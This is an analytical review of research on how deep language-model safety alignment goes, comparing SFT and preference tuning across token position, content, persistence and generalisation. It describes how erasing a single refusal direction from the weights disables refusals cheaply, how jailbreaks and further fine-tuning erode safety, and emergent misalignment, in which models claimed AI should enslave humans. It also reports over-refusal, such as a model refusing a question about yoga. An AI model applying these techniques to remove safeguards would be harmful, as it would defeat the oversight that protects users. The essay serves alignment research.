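Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, define alignment as shallow when the aligned model closely matches its training data over the first few tokens, and its predictions hardly differ from the base model's after some later position. They prove that, in both SFT and DPO, late tokens contribute little to the gradient if the base model already predicts them almost with certainty.

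In SFT, for instance, a token that already has a probability of 0.99 gets an upward push of only 0.01 on its logit. But when Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models, the probabilities of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The theorem may explain why training favours early tokens, but given those figures, later tokens should change too.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, makes a related argument about RLHF with a KL penalty. Let $h_t$ be the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. The pressure to reduce harm at position $t$ is then the average, over the model's own answers, of

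$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

This covariance is zero when every possible next token leads to the same expected harm. Suppose answers that open with "Sure" are always harmful and answers that open with "I cannot" never are. The opening then determines whether the answer is harmful, so the reward gives no reason to change any later choice, however long training lasts. In real answers, the opening doesn't determine harm so completely. All positions also share the same weights, so training on the opening can change later predictions too.

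Young proposes an extra penalty for failing to recover from harmful partial answers that come from outside the model. In the simplest case, this raises the log-odds of recovery by a fixed amount. An increase of 5, for example, would raise the chance of starting to recover at a given token from 1% to 60%. Qi, Panda and colleagues had already tried something similar by training a model on examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. This training increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens and often made the model harder to trick.

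Changing the data can deepen alignment without a new loss. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ran DPO on preference data introduced in stages and measured how strongly the trained models suppressed each token of unsafe answers. Suppression averaged 9.0 over tokens 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to train a model to reason about safety. The trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout its answers to safety prompts but low on general prompts.

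These results suggest that how far into a response alignment reaches depends heavily on the training data and the reward. No published study seems to have compared token-by-token divergence after SFT and after preference tuning on the same data.

Outputs may also fail to show some of what happens inside a model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted tokens that normally open the assistant's turn at various points in an answer, then read the model's activations there. The longer a harmful answer had run, the more clearly those activations distinguished it from a harmless one. A model's activations can therefore indicate that an answer is harmful even as the model continues it.

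### Content: style or substance

The superficial alignment hypothesis, from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, holds that alignment is shallow in content. Later that year, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues examined the idea token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an aligned model, such as Llama 2 Chat, answer a question. At each position, they gave the base model the answer so far and checked how high the aligned model's next token ranked in the base model's predictions. Most tokens ranked first, and the exceptions were often stylistic, such as linking phrases and safety disclaimers. The pattern appeared in models with SFT alone and in models with both SFT and RLHF. But those models had different developers and data, so the study can't show which method changes content less.

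The method can also understate a change, because it tests how the base model would continue the aligned model's answer, which the base model might never have begun. If an aligned model says "No" where its base would have said "Yes", and then gives its reasons, the method may count only one token as changed even though the advice has reversed.

Later work found limits to the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of alignment that amounts to simple restyling and added only that part to base models. This was enough for safety and reducing toxicity, but the restyled models did worse than fully aligned ones on school mathematics and truthfulness.

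*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) suggests why safety behaviour might depend on so little of the model. In the models studied, a broad representation of moral ideas formed during pretraining and survived alignment. Changing this representation in OLMo affected the model's moral judgements but hardly affected its refusals, which depended on a much narrower signal of harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that even if a few components control refusal, safety as a whole may be more than a filter on an otherwise unchanged model.

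Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters cite three unrelated kinds of evidence: that a model can be adapted with a few examples, with changes to a few weights, or with a good prompt. Critics exploit the vagueness of terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities".

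The paper instead proposes measuring a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs it to a given standard. The hypothesis is then that having a pretrained model makes the program needed much shorter. This definition is more precise, but it no longer separates style from substance, since a very short program could reverse every yes-or-no answer a model gives. It also applies equally to SFT and preference tuning.

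### When a model's expressed values change

Another test of content is a model's stance on issues such as abortion or immigration, which is neither factual knowledge nor format. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked such stances through SFT and then preference tuning. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

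The experiments used base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion weights) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion). Each model went through SFT on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral, mostly because the chatbot had declined to take a side. Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive.

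The models quickly picked up these leanings. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO, using two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report minimal or no change in the models' values. That description fits DPO, which moved no stance by more than 13 points in the UltraFeedback results they tabulate for three topics. It fits the other methods less well. PPO raised support for action on climate change by 20 points and SimPO by 27, which is more than Alpaca had moved the stance on immigration.

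They attribute the mostly small changes to the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style, so the model learned little about opinions from comparing them. To test this, they had Qwen2.5 72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answers as preferred in some runs and the opposing answers as preferred in others. The table shows how many percentage points the preferred stance gained in the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

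| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

On immigration, DPO moved the model's stance further than SFT on WildChat had. This is good evidence that preference tuning can change the substance of a model's answers as well as their style when the data contains a clear contrast.

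The differences between the three algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty and SimPO's to its fixed target margin. But they trained DPO at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ they used for PPO and SimPO, which could account for much of the gap. They also report that a smaller β kept DPO closer to the reference model, although in the RLHF objective it is a larger β that does this.

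Two of their other conclusions need care. They write that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already has but only partly instils an opposing one. Yet opposition to abortion rose by 90 points, so it can't have started above 10%. They also report that PPO had a much larger effect after SFT on Alpaca, raising opposition to immigration by 37 points. However, they report identical changes for Llama and Qwen in that condition, so at least one set must be wrong.

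The study doesn't report results for SFT on the preferred synthetic answers, which would have shown whether SFT shifts a model's stances as much as preference tuning does.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal report from 2026, describes a similar division between training stages in much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through stages such as reinforcement learning. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at a programming task. The researchers do not claim that the finding applies to other model families, and they say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

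Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing bad examples from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly for removing bad traits, although it should work if SFT sets these traits. Knowing which stage produces a trait therefore doesn't reveal which examples are responsible.

### Persistence: what further training undoes

Further training can quickly weaken a model's safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a small amount of training on harmful material removed most of Llama 2's refusals and changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. Harmless training can weaken safety too. In the bar exam experiment by Joshi and colleagues, for example, SFT halved the model's score for resisting jailbreaks. If refusing depends mostly on the first few tokens, a small change can undo it. Consistent with this, refusals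 lasted longer when Qi, Panda and colleagues limited how much the further training could change the model's predictions at those tokens.

Ji and colleagues give a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) and call the effect elasticity. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three, so the better a model predicts a dataset, the fewer bits it takes to store that dataset. In their theory, further training disturbs the compression of a small dataset more than that of a large one. Alignment datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so further training should erode aligned behaviour first and move the model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

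In experiments by Ji and colleagues, elasticity increased with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Their theory relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and they did not test the theory throughout pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

It is hard to tell from this evidence whether alignment lasts longer after SFT or after preference tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested a finished chat model, and elasticity depends on the size of each dataset, not on the loss. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes alignment from SFT and RLHF as often fragile, without singling out either method. A fair test would start with an SFT model and a preference-tuned model that refuse equally often, give both the same further training, and compare how quickly their refusals decline.

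### Reach: new situations

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared SFT and preference tuning more directly, testing models on prompts resembling their training data and on two sets that did not. The SFT model's error rate for harmlessness was 19% on familiar prompts, 60% on one unfamiliar set and 92% on the other. DPO's error rate was 14% on the set where SFT's was 60%.

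Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with SFT and with ORPO, the preference method whose loss includes imitation. They tested the models on 2,000 harmful prompts written to get around safety training and 250 harmless prompts that sound suspicious.

| Model | Harmful: answered by base | Harmful: answered after SFT | Harmful: answered after ORPO | Harmless: refused after SFT | Harmless: refused after ORPO |
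|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 47.8% | 21.8% | 59.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1% | 44.2% | 3.4% | 36.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 35.3% | 18.8% | 62.4% | 32.0% |

The SFT models answered more of the disguised harmful requests and refused more of the harmless ones than the ORPO models did. But ORPO used more safety data. It trained on 11,179 examples built from a safety dataset, while SFT used 4,000 prompts from that dataset and 16,000 harmless ones. ORPO also seems to have reduced general ability somewhat. On 200 knowledge questions, the Llama model scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT.

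SFT closed part of the gap with ORPO when the training examples included reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful. On another test set, the Llama model trained this way answered 6.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 34.3% after ordinary SFT and 1.2% after ORPO. But the added reasoning hardly helped on the 2,000 disguised prompts.

Preference methods also differ from one another. ORPO had strong results in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, but they note that its safety training generalised worst in the one by Janiak and colleagues. The preference data and the choice of test prompts may matter as much as whether a method uses preference comparisons.

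More refusals don't always mean better judgement in new situations. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes a model that deliberates before it answers and can change its decision in response to an argument. A justification could lead it to comply instead of refuse, and an incriminating detail could make it refuse a request that had seemed harmless. This might help a model handle cases its training never covered, but it also lets users argue the model out of refusing.

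## Whether a small change makes alignment shallow

The toxic components that survive DPO suggest an argument for distrusting preference tuning:

1. Preference tuning changes little of a model.
2. Training that changes little leaves the model's underlying dispositions as they were.
3. Dispositions that survive training return under pressure.

If all three claims hold, preference tuning produces alignment that is shallow in the sense that further training can undo it. The alignment may also be limited to ordinary prompts, if an unusual one is enough to override it.

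Preference tuning usually changes few stored weights, largely because developers use small learning rates and short runs, but it can greatly change a model's expressed values and internal representations. In the experiments on expressed values, DPO shifted a model's stance on abortion by up to 90 percentage points. DPO can also alter internal representations more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as preferred. DPO widened the typical angle between the model's activations for harmful and sound answers from 19° to 51–56°. SFT on the harmful answers alone narrowed it to 8–9°, a much smaller shift. DPO also moved the angle further than SFT in Qwen3 8B.

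### The refusal direction

The claim that small changes leave dispositions alone is harder to defend, partly because a small edit can easily switch off refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the hidden state over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones, which gave a direction. They repeated this at every layer and several token positions, then kept the direction that worked best on separate prompts.

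Let $\hat r$ be that direction, scaled to length 1. This formula removes it from a hidden state $x$:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x)$$

The term in brackets is the amount of $x$ that lies along $\hat r$. If $\hat r$ is (1, 0) and $x$ is (3, 5), the result is (0, 5). Removing the direction at every layer and token stopped most refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

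The same removal also works as a permanent edit to every matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden state:

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

Whether this edit is small depends on the measure. It has rank 1 in each matrix, the lowest rank a change can have, but it alters nearly every entry. If a matrix's output is spread about equally over all 4,096 directions of a hidden state as large as Llama 3 8B's, the edit changes the matrix by 1/√4,096 of its norm, or about 1.6%. That is more than the 0.09% change in Olmo 3's DPO stage and much less than the 16% change in its SFT stage.

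Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. The table shows the share each model answered, with and without its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation).

| Model | Aligned by | With system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Preference tuning | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | Preference tuning | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Preference tuning | 4.4% | 62.9% |
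| Qwen 7B | SFT | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | SFT | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | SFT | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edit worked on both groups, so dependence on a single direction is not unique to preference tuning. The table can't show which method makes refusals more robust, because the two model families also differ in many other ways.

The models kept most of their abilities. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 79.9% to 79.8%. However, scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

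Arditi and colleagues showed how to remove refusal from a finished model by erasing a single direction in its activations. This is strong evidence that a small internal change can alter behaviour across many kinds of request. It is weaker evidence about training, because the training that produced refusal may have changed much more than that one direction.

Later work qualifies this account. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including unsafe requests, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet amplifying any of them had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. With the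 safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests they normally decline for reasons other than safety.

### Tool use and thirteen trained numbers

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has produced a similar result. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version trained to call software tools, using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Amplifying one of the trained model's reserved features raised the share of prompts on which it called a correct tool by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82), though the test used only 40 prompts.

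The title overstates what the experiment shows. Shportko and colleagues amplified the feature in the already trained model. They found that it strongly controls tool use, but training may have changed other things too. With an ordinary crosscoder, they needed 33 features to get the largest effect. The behaviour was also easy to shift, since replacing the trained model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction of them was enough to raise its success from 19% to 50%, averaged over 48 crosscoders. The researchers describe the effect as a change in how readily the model calls tools, and do not claim that training gave it a new ability.

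*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) tests more directly how small a change training needs to make. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights reached 91% on a set of school mathematics problems after GRPO with checkable rewards trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The update contains very little information, but it changes many weights because each number controls a fixed pattern of changes. SFT worked best with at least a million trained numbers.

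### Broad effects of narrow training

Some small changes affect behaviour far outside the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class.

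A low-rank change to the weights can produce this effect, which is called emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on risky financial advice. They used a large scaling factor, so the update may not have been small in size despite its low rank.

A more restricted update can have a broader effect than a less restricted one. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on the insecure code in two ways, with the same number of steps. With a rank-32 adapter, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. They suggest that the adapter had too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate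 habit, so it strengthened a general "misaligned persona" that the model already had. The pattern depends on the data, however, and full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made about a fifth of the answers misaligned.

All of these experiments used SFT. Puri and Prakash compared SFT directly with DPO, and their results suggest the opposite. After SFT on the harmful answers, 1.2–8% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none of 800 after DPO on the pairs containing those answers. DPO still had some effect beyond its training topic. The table shows the share of 799 new pairs, covering eight kinds of advice, in which the model assigned the harmful answer a higher probability than the sound one.

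| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8% | 54–56% | 67–71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.5% | 46–47% | 30–31% |

In Llama, DPO changed this ranking more than SFT did, but the model still wrote no misaligned answers. This is possible because DPO can reverse which of two answers is more likely while both remain unlikely.

A preference loss can still generalise widely. Puri and Prakash also trained a reward model on the medical pairs, and it went from never preferring the harmful answer to preferring it in 88% of the new pairs. In RLHF, such a reward model would reward bad advice about law, careers and home repairs.

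### Abilities and tendencies

A defender of the argument can reply that the model could already call tools, refuse requests or write like a villain, and that these small changes affected only when it did so.

There is good evidence for the reply. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on particular questions before narrow training to predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt took their persona direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.8% of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Recognising harm also seems to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes work in which a model still represented a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal.

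But the reply changes what "dispositions" means. If they are abilities, small changes tend to leave them in place, but a model can keep an ability without the behaviour returning. A model that can write threatening dialogue for a novel is no danger to its users unless something makes it threaten them. If dispositions are what a model tends to do by default, the refusal edit and the insecure code both show that small changes can alter them across many situations. To be plausible, the argument's second claim has to be about abilities, but its conclusion is worrying only if it is about tendencies.

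A more careful version would be that small changes leave abilities intact, and that bringing back an intact ability takes less effort than creating a missing one. Emergent misalignment partially tests this with the roles reversed, since the small change is the harmful one. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used adapters to misalign models, then found that training them on good answers on almost any topic and task brought misalignment close to zero.

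The speed of such reversals is hard to interpret. In the rank-1 experiment by Rao and colleagues, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers equalised the lengths, they could misalign the model again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that measured rates of misalignment also depend on which judge scores the answers. None of these studies compared how easily small and large changes reverse, which is what the argument is about.

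### Whether a large change goes deeper

The dense updates of SFT are a poor reason to think that large changes make alignment deep, because much of a large update may have little effect on behaviour. Olmo 3's SFT stage, for instance, moved the weights much further than its DPO stage but changed the model's outputs far less relative to the size of the update.

Suppose the part of an update that produces refusals has length 1, and the rest is drift of length 10 at right angles to it. The whole update has length √101, or about 10.05. Reversing only the refusal part restores the old behaviour, even though the model is still 10 units from where it started. The drift therefore makes the update larger without making the refusals harder to remove.

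Experiments on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, support this. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, examined 30 models that had unlearned some facts and measured how much of that knowledge came back after further training. How far the weights had moved was only weakly related to how well the removal lasted (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that larger changes always lasted better). A score based on which weights had moved had a much stronger correlation, −0.78. The score is high when an update falls on weights that matter more for the unwanted facts than for everything else. Training on unrelated text barely changes such weights, so updates to them tend to last.

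The size of a change can still matter. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed an ability in a model, damaged a copy of that model by shrinking all its weights and adding noise, then repaired the copy by training it to imitate the suppressed model. More damage made the ability harder to bring back, but also made the repair take more compute. The large change destroyed the old mechanisms, and the repair rebuilt only the desired behaviour. Ordinary SFT has no step designed to do this.

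### Two models that behave alike

Two hypothetical models give identical answers to every possible input. A developer made model A by altering a single direction in an older model, and model B by altering every weight. Which model is more deeply aligned?

No prompt can settle the question, because the models respond identically to every input, including jailbreaks and half-written harmful answers. Their alignment is equally deep in position, content and reach, and can differ only in persistence.

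The number of altered weights also doesn't show whether alignment is shallow. The rotation experiment by Zhu and colleagues changed many weights without changing the outputs. If a developer applied such rotations throughout model A to make model B, every weight would differ, but B would have the same weakness as A, along a different direction.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that two networks can produce the same output while working differently inside. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from orderly, reusable parts and the other from disorganised fragments. Changing individual weights varied the picture in far more meaningful ways in the orderly network than in the disorganised one.

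Lee, Foote and colleagues ran a close version of the thought experiment with language models. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until their outputs nearly matched. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to copy the same outputs.

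When all three models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The model that had started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the one that had never seen Korean. Training on outputs had hidden the bilingual model's old ability without removing it, even though the outputs matched almost perfectly.

The same test would help to separate A from B. Researchers would fine-tune both models on the same small set of harmful examples, at several learning rates, and record how quickly the old behaviour returned. A third model that had never behaved that way would show what real removal looks like. The researchers would also search each model afresh for the single direction that best restores the behaviour. Model A must have such a direction, and Model B may have one too, since Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction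 in all 13 models they studied, even though none of the developers had set out to alter just one direction.

### The case for small changes

A small change can be the better choice even when persistence matters. A model that has lost its knowledge of poisons can't help anyone misuse them, but it also can't tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If training leaves that knowledge in place and changes only the situations in which the model uses it, the model can still warn the parent.

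Small changes may also be easier to inspect. When Arditi and colleagues added a jailbreak string to harmful requests, activity along the refusal direction in a small Qwen model fell to about the level for harmless requests, so a developer who monitors that direction might notice some attacks. This applies to changes that involve few directions or features. An update scattered across a fifth of a model's weights is also sparse, but it is much harder to interpret.

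Finding a direction linked to a behavior doesn't guarantee that steering along it will control the behavior. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned persona while training it on harmful medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. They think the persona was only one part of how the model learned from that data.

Attackers can also find a direction that developers can find. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusals from a 70-billion-weight model cost less than $5 in computing. That attack requires access to the weights, so it matters most for models that anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private is at greater risk from unusual prompts and, if it lets customers fine-tune its models, from further training.
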